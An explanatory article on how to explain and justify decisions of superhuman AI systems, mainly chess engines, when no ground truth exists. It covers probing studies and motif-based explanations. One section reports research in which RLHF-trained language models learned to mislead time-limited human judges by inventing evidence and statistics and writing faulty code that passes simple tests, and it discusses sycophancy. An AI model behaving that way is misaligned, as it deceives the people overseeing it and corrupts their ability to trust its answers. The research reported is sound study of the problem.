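# Explaining and justifying the decisions of strong AI systems when no ground truth is available

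## How a strong system chooses, and when its choice cannot be marked

People usually test a computer system against answers they already have. For example, they compare a program's readings of X-rays with diagnoses that surgeons later confirmed. Answers known to be correct independently of the system being tested are called ground truth. Some decisions have no ground truth available. In several fields, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now choose better than any person, so no human examiner can mark their choices. In other fields, nobody can find out what the right choice would have been. It is then difficult to explain a decision, which means giving an account of why the system made it or what makes it good. It is also difficult to justify the decision, which means showing what entitles a person to believe it is right or to act on it.

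Chess offers the clearest cases. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses a position in which White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5 in chess notation) and keep attacking. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, plays Qc1. The queen retreats to White's first row, and the other pieces regroup towards the far side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to prepare, but AlphaZero calculates that only this plan keeps White's advantage. An earlier and fuller version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that a grandmaster who had a fixed time for the position chose Rxh5 and thought it was White's only way to reach equality.

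The four grandmasters in the experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and a stronger human panel to judge AlphaZero's choices would be hard to assemble. Before any teaching, their choices matched AlphaZero's on 13 of 52 puzzles. The researchers counted a match as correct and everything else as wrong, so they used AlphaZero's own choices as the standard.

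A different engine could check AlphaZero's work. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) takes Stockfish 18 as the strongest engine available, based on a public rating list. But Stockfish's own choices are then just as hard to check. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4 where Stockfish's first choice is c4, and there is no stronger player who could judge between the two moves.

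### From legal moves to a choice

An engine is a program that plays a board game by searching sequences of moves and scoring the resulting positions. It starts from the legal moves. In chess, White has 20 at the start of the game and often 30 or more later. For each move, the engine lists the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and so on. This produces a tree of possible games, whose depth is the number of half-moves, or plies, from the current position to the end of a branch.

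Hardly any branch reaches the end of the game, so the engine needs a way to score unfinished positions. Programmers used to write the scoring rule by hand, giving points for things such as pieces and a safe king. Modern engines use a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a training process adjusts until its outputs fit the training data. AlphaZero trained only on games it played against itself, and it reaches superhuman strength when search and network work together (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*).

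The last step carries the scores from the ends of the branches back to the move being chosen. The classic rule is minimax, which gives a position the highest value among the positions reachable from it when White is to move, and the lowest when Black is to move. In an invented example, White has two moves, a capture that wins a knight and a quiet retreat, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are in pawns, from White's side.

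| White's move | Black's reply | Score after the reply | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | a | +3.0 | |
| Capture | b | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Retreat | c | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Retreat | d | +0.6 | |

The capture has the best single outcome and the better average, but Black will choose reply b, so the capture is worth −0.5. Black's best answer to the retreat still leaves White at +0.4, so the engine retreats.

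Suppose the engine now searches one half-move deeper and finds that after reply c White has only two continuations, which score −0.8 and −1.1. White would take the better of them, so the position after reply c is worth −0.8 instead of +0.4. If the other three scores stay the same, the retreat falls to −0.8 while the capture stays at −0.5, and the engine switches to the capture. Its choice changed only because the first search gave a wrong estimate of one position.

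Deeper search repairs some errors of this kind, but the time it takes grows very fast. With 30 moves at every turn, eight half-moves lead to about 656 billion positions. A machine that scores ten million positions a second would need some 18 hours for them, and nearly two years for ten half-moves. Engines therefore skip most of the tree. According to Stockfish's published FAQ, the program discards more than 90% of moves, looks only briefly at many others, and follows a few important lines well past the nominal depth. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, or roughly 640 million positions. The FAQ also says that the program sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search of every move would have found. A score at depth 50 thus depends both on the network's estimates at the ends of the branches and on many guesses about which branches to skip.

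AlphaZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search. For each position, its network estimates the result and gives each move a probability, which is used to pick out candidates. The search runs down the tree many times. At each position it favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. When a run reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the search includes that score in the running average of every position on the way down. The search visits good replies more often, so they come to dominate the average. In the table above, the capture would look excellent after one visit to reply a, but its average would fall to −0.15 after nine further visits to reply b, and to about −0.47, close to the minimax value, after ninety-nine. AlphaZero then plays the move that the search favours most.

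### What the number means

Engines traditionally report their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 once meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Neural network evaluations depend on much besides material, so a centipawn no longer corresponds to a hundredth of a pawn. Stockfish's developers now scale the score so that +1.00 (100 centipawns) means a 50% chance of winning. They set the scale using games Stockfish played against itself, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. A score of 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, and in games like these a draw is then almost certain.

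The chess site Lichess converts the same number differently, turning a score of *c* centipawns into a winning percentage of 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)). Press and Golubev note that, on this formula, an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns is roughly a 57–61% chance of winning. A level position comes out at 50%, with no separate figure for draws. Neither conversion is a mistake, because a chance of winning depends on the players and the conditions, which a bare "+1.00" leaves out.

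With perfect play by both sides, a chess position is won for White, won for Black, or drawn, so no position has a true value of "+0.4". The engine's fractional score reflects how much it has left unresolved, expressed as chances for some pair of imperfect players.

### Games measure strength, and moves go unmarked

Although the scores are only estimates, people believe that engines are superhuman because the engines win. Chess's Elo rating system predicts the score of a match from the difference between two ratings, so a match result can be used to estimate that difference. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. That result is convincing, but under the usual Elo formula a 58.5% score amounts to a lead of only about 60 points. Measuring such differences accurately between top engines takes tens of thousands of games. The gap between Stockfish and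 people is hard to measure because it is so large. A human would have to play Stockfish until they had accumulated a handful of wins and draws, so a rating on the human scale is next to impossible to establish.

All of this evidence concerns whole games. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the same distinction between games, where anybody can see who won, and individual moves, where humans cannot determine the truth. Suppose an engine makes one serious error in every thousand moves. About 94% of its 60-move games would contain no serious error, and in many of the others a weaker opponent would fail to exploit it. The engine would keep winning matches, and the scores would not reveal the bad moves.

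In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that DeepMind estimated a human would choose with a probability of one in 10,000. That figure doesn't measure how good the move was. AlphaGo won the game, but the win also depended on every move that both sides made afterwards, so the result alone could not show that move 37 was strong, though it may well have been as strong as Go players now believe.

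A superhuman program can still make a gross error in a single decision. Fluri and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, at a setting that is still superhuman. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended the rook move Re8. After the move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because Re8 gives White a chance to checkmate. (They found the case by comparing the engine's scores with one another, a method discussed in its own section below.) This error could be confirmed because the checkmate was close and the rules of chess define checkmate independently of any engine's calculations. The case against Rxh5 in the AlphaZero position cannot be settled this way.

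One could try to settle that case by playing hundreds of games from the position, half with Qc1 and half with Rxh5. This would be better evidence than a match result, since the games would be identical up to the disputed move. But if engines play the remaining moves, the result depends on dozens of later engine moves that nobody has marked either. If humans play them, the test measures which move serves humans better, and that may be a different question.

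### Four ways in which ground truth can be missing

The AlphaZero position has a correct answer, but finding it would take too much computation. Chess is a finite game with no hidden information, so the minimax rule would give the exact value of every position if the search could run each branch to checkmate or a draw. McGrath and colleagues count this "ultimately verifiable 'truth' in the position" among the attractions of chess for research. Computers have done the whole calculation and stored the results for positions with very few pieces. For nearly all others, including almost any middlegame, nobody has the answer or any prospect of getting it.

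A forecast lacks ground truth for the more ordinary reason that the event has not happened yet. Fluri and colleagues (2023) used the example of a program that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. No amount of computation could have marked that forecast in 2023. Once the tournament is over, anyone can say whether Argentina won, but that single result cannot show that 50% was the right probability, or that 20% would have been wrong. Judging the forecaster fairly requires many forecasts.

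Some decisions prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to check them. If a court jails a suspect because a program predicts that the suspect would commit another crime if released, the court will never learn whether the program was right. Suppose the program recommends jail for 40 of 100 suspects and release for the other 60, the court follows its recommendations, and 6 of those released commit another crime. The court then knows that the program was right about 54 of the people released, but not how many of the 40 in jail would have offended. The program's accuracy over the whole group could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Waiting will not narrow the range, because the court cannot go back and try the other decision, as one can with a move in chess.

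People also dispute whether some questions have a correct answer at all. For example, knowing which suspects would offend would not settle how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one assault. Some philosophers think this question has a true answer, as a question about chess does, while others think it has none apart from people's attitudes or agreements. Until that is settled, it is unclear whether a program's moral verdicts can be right or wrong.

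A decision can have several of these problems at once, as the bail decision does, and the remedies differ. More computation makes a chess score more accurate but doesn't help with a forecast. Waiting shows whether a forecast was right, but not what a jailed suspect would have done if released. Saying only that a decision "has no ground truth" therefore leaves out what readers most need to know, namely which of these problems it has.

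### Estimating the right answer and defining it

In chess, the move with the highest engine score is not necessarily the best move, even when that score is the best guide anyone has. The minimax rule gives both the true value of a position and the engine's score, but it starts from different information. The true value is computed from the complete tree, where every branch ends in a win, a loss or a draw under the rules of chess, while the score is computed from a small selection of branches, most of which end in a network's estimates. The score can therefore be wrong, even if nobody can compute the true value to check it. Fluri and colleagues describe the ground truth in such cases as "unknown (but it exists)". The fall from 68% to 0% in the Leela position is an example of an estimate that was wrong.

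A standard that defines the right answer cannot be wrong in this way. The rules of chess define checkmate, for example, so they cannot be wrong about it. Confusion arises when the same output is used as both an estimate and a definition. In the grandmaster experiment, AlphaZero's choice was an estimate of the best move, but the marking scheme used it to define the correct answer. A grandmaster who found a better move, or one that was equally good, would have lost the point. Equally good moves were a real possibility. Schut and colleagues report a drawn position in which AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 and the grandmaster wanted to move it to e1, or else to move the king. They concede that the puzzle taught little, because many other moves were viable. The figure of 13 out of 52 is a sound measure of agreement with AlphaZero, but it shows how often the grandmasters were right only if AlphaZero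 was right every time and no other move was as good.

An estimate can also be accurate but measure something other than what the user wants to know. In another of the puzzles, AlphaZero, playing Black, moved a pawn to g4, which forces an immediate draw. Perfect play leads to a draw anyway, so for AlphaZero every drawing move had the same value. A grandmaster called g4 "practically definitely a wrong move", since Black could have played on at no risk and given a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. The two agree about the position, but AlphaZero's score estimates the result against an equally strong opponent, while the grandmaster cared about the result against a person. Marking the move as right or wrong therefore requires first choosing which of these results to judge it by.

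For the retreat to c1, AlphaZero gave a main line as well as a score. The line runs for fifteen half-moves, through 43.Bxc6 and 44.Nb3, and ends with the evaluation that White is better. A strong player can follow every move, but asking why White is better in the final position only produces a longer line that ends in another evaluation. How can anyone justify such a decision when the system's own score seems to be the only standard for it? There may be other standards, since chess has rules, a forecast can be compared with what happens, and a blunder such as Re8 can be discovered without a stronger player's help.

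## Explaining a choice and justifying it

A player who sees AlphaZero retreat its queen to c1 and asks "why this move?" could want any of three things. The first is the cause of the choice, meaning what made the program choose Qc1 over Rxh5. The second is the merit of the move, meaning the features of the position that make Qc1 good, whether or not a computer ever analyzed it. The third is the grounds for believing that the move is good. Between two human players, a single reply often covers all three. If one says "I saw that your rook had no escape square", the remark gives both the cause and the merit, and the other player can check it by looking at the board. With a computer, an answer to one of these questions may not help answer the others.

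In some chess positions, a sequence of moves can justify a choice without explaining what caused it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. This line shows why the knight move is good. It also gives anyone reason to believe that the move is good, because a beginner with a board can confirm that Black had no alternative and that the final position is checkmate. But the line doesn't show why a program chose the move. The program could have calculated the mate, copied the move from a stored game or picked it at random, and the line would be just as convincing.

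A chess program could ignore the position and always play the legal move whose name comes first in the alphabet. Eventually one of those moves will win a game, and it will be as good as if a grandmaster had found it. Everyone can know exactly what caused the move, but nobody has a reason to expect a move chosen alphabetically to be good. The same problem is less obvious in a real network. The Leela network in Jenner and colleagues' study contains 109 million adjustable numbers. A printout of every multiplication it performed on the puzzle would fully and accurately explain why it chose the knight move, but would teach a chess player nothing about the knight or the mate. A similar printout that included the search would explain Leela's blunder Re8 equally well.

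People can also have good reason to believe that a decision is right without knowing what makes it right. An engine's long record of wins is some evidence that its next move is good, and mathematicians can have good reason to accept a theorem that none of them could explain if a computer has checked the proof. AlphaZero's main line for Qc1 partly explains what makes the move good, since it shows where the pieces go, but a player who accepts the evaluation at the end of that line is still relying on AlphaZero.

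### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it seems right to the person judging it. "The move came first in the alphabet" is a faithful explanation of the invented program's choice, but no chess player would find it plausible. "The rook takes over the open file" is plausible but not faithful, because it has nothing to do with how the program chose. That explanation may still be true of the position, and a student could learn more from it than from the faithful one.

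How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on what the listener wants to do with the explanation. Someone who can check a decision's merits directly, as with the mate on h4, loses nothing if the program guessed. When listeners can't check the merits, they have to judge the decision by how it was made, so they need an accurate account of that process. "The engine examined every reply for eight half-moves" gives some reason to trust a move only if the engine really did so. People usually have to rely on such accounts when there is no ground truth, which is a good reason to look for faithful explanations, even though a faithful explanation may describe a bad process.

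### Concepts and look-ahead inside game networks

We can put a network's reasons into words only if its internal numbers correspond to something people have words for. McGrath and colleagues looked for such correspondences in AlphaZero. They expressed each chess concept as a formula that gives a value for any position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some formulas from the hand-written scoring rule in Stockfish 8, an older version of the Stockfish chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. They then ran positions from human games through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. To predict the value of one concept, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, and tested it on new positions.

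The probes predicted many concepts well. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the probe for Stockfish 8's total score exceeded 0.75 after ten of AlphaZero's 20 layers. Probes for a threatened checkmate became more accurate in deeper layers, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. The probes could barely predict other concepts, many of them about pawns.

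A good prediction doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlations and point out that a probe may pick up something else that tends to accompany the concept. They also found no clear threshold between 0 and 1 above which a concept counts as present. Their standard of comparison, Stockfish 8's rule, was somewhat arbitrary too. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than the rule did, White could take Black's queen. The rule can leave such captures out because Stockfish's search deals with them, so the probe's "error" may have reflected a sensible assessment by AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues were studying the network's "intuitive" play and did not set out to "determine the truth in the position".

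Jenner and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing Leela's activations and measuring how the output changed. They used Leela's policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, without the search. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle they prepared a slightly altered position, for instance with one piece added or removed, that strongly affected the network's choice. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could run the original puzzle but swap in the altered position's activations for one square at one layer. If the swap changes the output a lot, the choice depended on information held at that square.

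In the knight puzzle, the important square in the middle layers is h4, where the rook will give checkmate on White's next turn. The pattern held on average across the set of puzzles. In layer 10, swapping the landing square of the player's next move cut the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential of the other squares had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

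They also found one number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

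These findings support a faithful but partial explanation: the network preferred the knight move partly because it had already represented the rook move that follows. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

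### Good look-ahead, wrong move

None of this shows that a move is good. Jenner and colleagues knew which moves were correct because the puzzles came with solutions, and they kept only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They read off which move it would have chosen if its computation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different move in its final output.

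The look-ahead in these puzzles worked much as it does in solved ones. The same squares mattered, and a probe recovered the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The failures came from the late layers, which tend to favour safe moves. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

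The experiment gives a faithful explanation of many mistakes, in which the network found the winning move but a preference for safety overrode it. A player without the solution, however, could not tell from a late change of move alone whether the last layers had thrown away a win or corrected an error. The late layers usually improve the choice. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network rated about 600 Elo points above the version without the last layer. In one puzzle, earlier layers ranked captures and then checks highest, all of which lose, and only the final output found the winning knight sacrifice.

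Disagreement between the network's outputs may be a better warning. Besides the output that chooses moves, Leela has one that estimates the result of the game. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than after the move the network chose. This comparison doesn't require knowing the solution, but its value as a warning depends on how often the two outputs also disagree when the chosen move is good. Given enough search, the full engine finds the winning moves anyway, without anyone inspecting the network.

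### Recovering a move from its explanation

Large language models can explain a chess move in fluent English, so nobody has to decode their activations, but the explanation may have little to do with the choice. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, as a calculation, and as a lesson. Parfenova removed the names of moves from the explanations and gave each one, with the position, to a decoder model, which had to guess the move.

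When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the move it had originally chosen in 38–40% of cases and the correct move in only 6–9%. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because GPT-4.1-mini had found the correct move in about 8% of its attempts and a legal move in only about half, so most of its explanations were for wrong moves. The test therefore shows little about strong chess programs, but it does show that an explanation can be fluent when the move is bad.

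The higher figure is also less impressive than it looks. It fell to 7–8% when another model, Llama-3.3-70B, did the decoding, and to 6–10% with Qwen3-32B. A model that decodes its own explanation may choose the same move again because it sees the same position, whether or not the explanation helps. Parfenova measured how much the explanations helped the other two decoders on a subset of 50 puzzles. Llama recovered the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the position alone and 7.3% with the masked explanation. For Qwen, the figures were 0.7% and 2.0%. Both gains were too small to distinguish from chance. With the move names left in, recovery rose to 68% and 74%, mostly because the text then revealed the answer.

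Parfenova checked whether each explanation mentioned a motif that players would expect in that type of ending, such as promoting a pawn or bringing the king into play. Mentioning such a motif was much more strongly associated with better recovery than with better moves.

| Type of ending | Expected motif | Chosen move recovered | Chosen move correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | absent | 26% | 11% |
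| Pawn | present | 55% | 14% |
| Rook | absent | 40% | 14% |
| Rook | present | 52% | 9% |

Some of these groups are small (only 27 pawn-ending explanations lacked an expected motif), and the link between motifs and recovery was no longer clear once Parfenova controlled for other features of the puzzles and explanations. Still, the figures provide no evidence that a move is more likely to be right because its explanation uses the right words.

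Irrelevant explanations could make a model less accurate. Parfenova asked another model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rank every legal move in 50 puzzles. In one comparison, it put the correct move among its top three 42% of the time when given only the position, but 26% of the time when also given a brief explanation from a different puzzle. In a second comparison, adding calculations from a different puzzle lowered the rate from 40% to 22%.

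Parfenova calls recovery a "behavioral proxy for faithfulness", but the proxy can fail in two ways. An explanation composed after the fact could identify the move perfectly yet be unrelated to what caused the choice, and a faithful explanation such as "it resembled moves in the training data" would not identify any move. A test of merit must use a different criterion, such as whether the explanation separates the move from its closest rivals or helps people find good moves in new positions.

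### When approval stops being evidence

If nobody can determine what caused a system's answer or check its merits, people may rely on whether the answer seems right to a competent judge. The judge's approval is evidence, but training the system to win that approval can weaken it as evidence. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, half of them right, and a judge who cannot look up the truth approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Developers then train the system to win the judge's approval. The training doesn't make more of the answers right, but it makes the wrong ones convincing enough that the judge approves 80% of them.

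| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Wrong answers approved | 100 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| All answers approved | 550 | 850 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 82% | 53% |

This can happen without the judge becoming careless, because the same standards let through more wrong answers once those answers look better. After the training, an approved answer is barely more likely to be right than one picked at random. But the approval rate has risen from 55% to 85%, so a developer who watched only that number would think the system had improved a great deal.

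In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right, and the judge approves a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of approved answers that are right is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). Approval supports an answer only if *a* is larger than *b*. If the judge approved 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, approval would carry no information. A high *p* can hide the loss, because most approved answers are still right. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same training would lower the share of approved answers that are right from 98% to 91%, only one percentage point above what people could have assumed without a judge.

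To measure *b*, somebody has to know which answers are wrong. The judge in the example doesn't know, so cannot notice the change from 20% to 80%.

### Models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict human ratings, then adjust a language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. In the first task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and readers had three minutes to judge it. Other readers, with no time limit, had established the correct answers. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. For this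 task, Wen and colleagues replaced the predicted ratings with an automatic reward for any program that passed the two simplest available tests.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
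| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls the result a "performance illusion" and reports that true correctness fell by 1.8 points in the case where approval rose by 9.4. The judges in these experiments started out weaker than the invented judge, and the shift was smaller. If half the answers were right and the judges approved 90% of those, the rise in the share of wrong answers approved, from 41% to 65%, would lower the chance that an approved answer is right from 69% to 58%.

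Wen and colleagues also looked at how wrong answers escaped notice. Models invented evidence both before and after the training, but readers found the later inventions, which included some made-up statistics, more convincing. Before the training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. Afterwards, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

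The training signal seems to have made the difference. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, but this remedy requires ground truth. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect faulty programs with a probe that looks inside the network, and it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly for other researchers, on a model they had deliberately trained to write faulty programs.

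The study used models with seven billion parameters, already small by 2024 standards, and tested two tasks with judges who had limited time. The size of the effect may well differ for current systems, or for judges with a day to spend on each answer. The problem doesn't depend on those details, because developers can run into it whenever they reward approval and some errors are hard to see.

Later work has focused on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier findings that human raters tend to prefer answers matching a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when such preferences carry over from the raters'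 data into a model's behaviour.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a much broader claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They coin "Epistemia" for situations in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. This description of users fits the experiments well. Their argument that nothing inside a language model distinguishes true continuations from false ones is harder to accept. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models contained the correct answer, and researchers could read it from intermediate layers, but the final output shown to users was wrong, in some cases because of sycophancy.

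A user without ground truth cannot reliably make up for weak scrutiny by challenging the answer, because if the answer changes, the user cannot tell whether it went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changes 4–11% of answers, although the question contains no new information. The paper suggests that training on approval has taught models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, but this is a conjecture, since the study could not examine the models' internals.

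## Explanations that work on new positions

Chess teachers usually explain a move so that students can apply the idea in other games. Suppose a bishop sacrifice on h7 worked because the knight that usually guards that square had left f6. A student who learns this can look for the same opportunity in later games and expect the sacrifice to fail more often when the knight is still on f6. The student can test these predictions on positions the teacher never mentioned. "The bishop was very strong on h7" fits the original game just as well, but it doesn't help the student judge whether the sacrifice will work in another game.

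One way to test an explanation without relying on how convincing it sounds is to apply its main idea to positions that weren't used to produce it, and count how often the idea separates the good ones from the bad. Press and Golubev ran this kind of test on language models, and Schut and colleagues ran one on grandmasters.

### Comparing a move with its rival

Any chess move changes many facts about the board, so "why this move?" is too broad a question to test. Press and Golubev ask for a contrastive explanation, which names something that becomes true after one move but not after a particular alternative. In the Carlsen–Anand game, for example, they compare Stockfish's c4 with Anand's d4. The difference might be a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), a restricted piece, or generally more active pieces.

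Such a feature may take several moves to appear, so Press and Golubev have Stockfish play on for both sides after each of the two moves, branching into several plausible continuations. They keep only quiet positions, where neither king is in check and no capture is about to win material. Positives are positions that follow the better move and preserve its advantage, and negatives are positions that follow the weaker move. The explainer writes a motif, a small Python program that reads a position and should return True for positives and False for negatives.

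Many useless motifs can separate the positives from the negatives. In one example, where the better move is cxd4 and the alternative is Qxb5, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" does this but has little to do with why one side stands better. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev add nearby negatives. These follow the better move and stay on a good line until late, when the player with the advantage loses it by making a weaker move. Black still has a pawn on d6 in the nearby negative, so the motif returns True where it should return False.

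The test used 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move scored between +75 and +125 centipawns, and the alternative was at least 75 centipawns worse. A language model saw four positives and four negatives and proposed a motif. The motif was then used to classify 24 positions the model had not seen, made up of eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. Its score was the lowest of its accuracies on the three kinds. A motif that was right on all eight positives, seven negatives and two nearby negatives would score 25%, despite being right on 17 of the 24 positions.

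### Building a library of motifs

When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for general chess ideas that explained the difference, the models mostly described the boards they were shown. One motif from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Another, from Claude Fable 5, checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. Both motifs fitted the examples but also held on every nearby negative, so they scored zero.

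Their own method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), first collects motifs that matter in chess generally, then looks for the ones that fit a particular move. To collect the motifs, they assembled 200,000 positions from online games, half of which Stockfish rated clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. A language model proposes a motif, and the system measures how often it holds in each half. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.

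BinProp rejects a motif if the gap is one point or less. To limit repetition, it also checks whether more than 70% of the better positions where the new motif holds also satisfy a motif already in the library. If so, the new motif replaces the old one if its gap is larger and is otherwise rejected. The model then receives the results, including some positions that its motifs failed to sort, and proposes another motif. This repeats for 100 rounds.

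To explain a particular move, BinProp tests the motifs in its library on the four positives and four negatives for that move. It ranks each motif by its general gap multiplied by its fit, which is the lower of its accuracies on the two groups. In a 2022 game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, it found a motif that combined level material with pressure on the enemy king. White's bishop on d3 attacked g6 and h7, and the queen on a3 attacked f8, while Black had no such attacks near White's king. A script writes out these facts, a language model makes them readable, and another script checks the claims it can verify against the board. The score depends only on the Python program, so it does not measure how well the final sentences convey the idea.

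| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 26.5 (22.0 to 31.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 24.2 (21.0 to 27.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 16.9 (13.2 to 20.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 14.4 (10.5 to 18.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 4.2 (−0.4 to 8.8) |
| Average of all eight models | 7.9% | 23.5% | 15.7 (13.5 to 17.9) |

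BinProp raised every model's average score on chess, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain could be due to chance. It also raised every model's score on Go and shogi (Japanese chess). On draughts, it raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

The scores are low and easy to misread. A rule that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%, more than any model achieved on chess, because the score is the lowest of three counts out of eight, which would usually be two, three or four. This comparison is somewhat unfair to real motifs. Positions from the same game resemble one another, so a feature such as a pawn on d6 tends to be present in nearly all of a group or hardly any of it. An irrelevant feature is then likely to fail a whole group and score close to zero. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods, but 29.6% does not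 mean that three in ten explanations are right.

It is also unclear which parts of BinProp produce the gain. In shorter runs, Press and Golubev had models propose motifs without feedback or access to earlier proposals. Given about the same amount of text, three of the four strongest models did better this way than with the full loop, though each condition had only one run. Checking motifs against the eight example positions had the clearest benefit. When motifs were ranked by their general gap alone, removing this check cut Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%. Among the motifs that passed the check, choosing at random worked about as well as BinProp's ranking.

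A motif that scores well may still be of little use to a person. Twenty of Opus 5's 30 chess motifs focus on a single idea, but 19 of Fable 5's 20 combine several. One of these, "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge", requires a safe position and either an extra pawn with the queens off the board (plus further conditions) or level material with at least two of eight listed advantages. A computer can evaluate this in milliseconds, but few players could use it during a game. Press and Golubev also point out that such motifs may hold for different reasons in different positions, so a good score doesn't guarantee that there is one idea to learn.

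### Preferring, using and checking commentary

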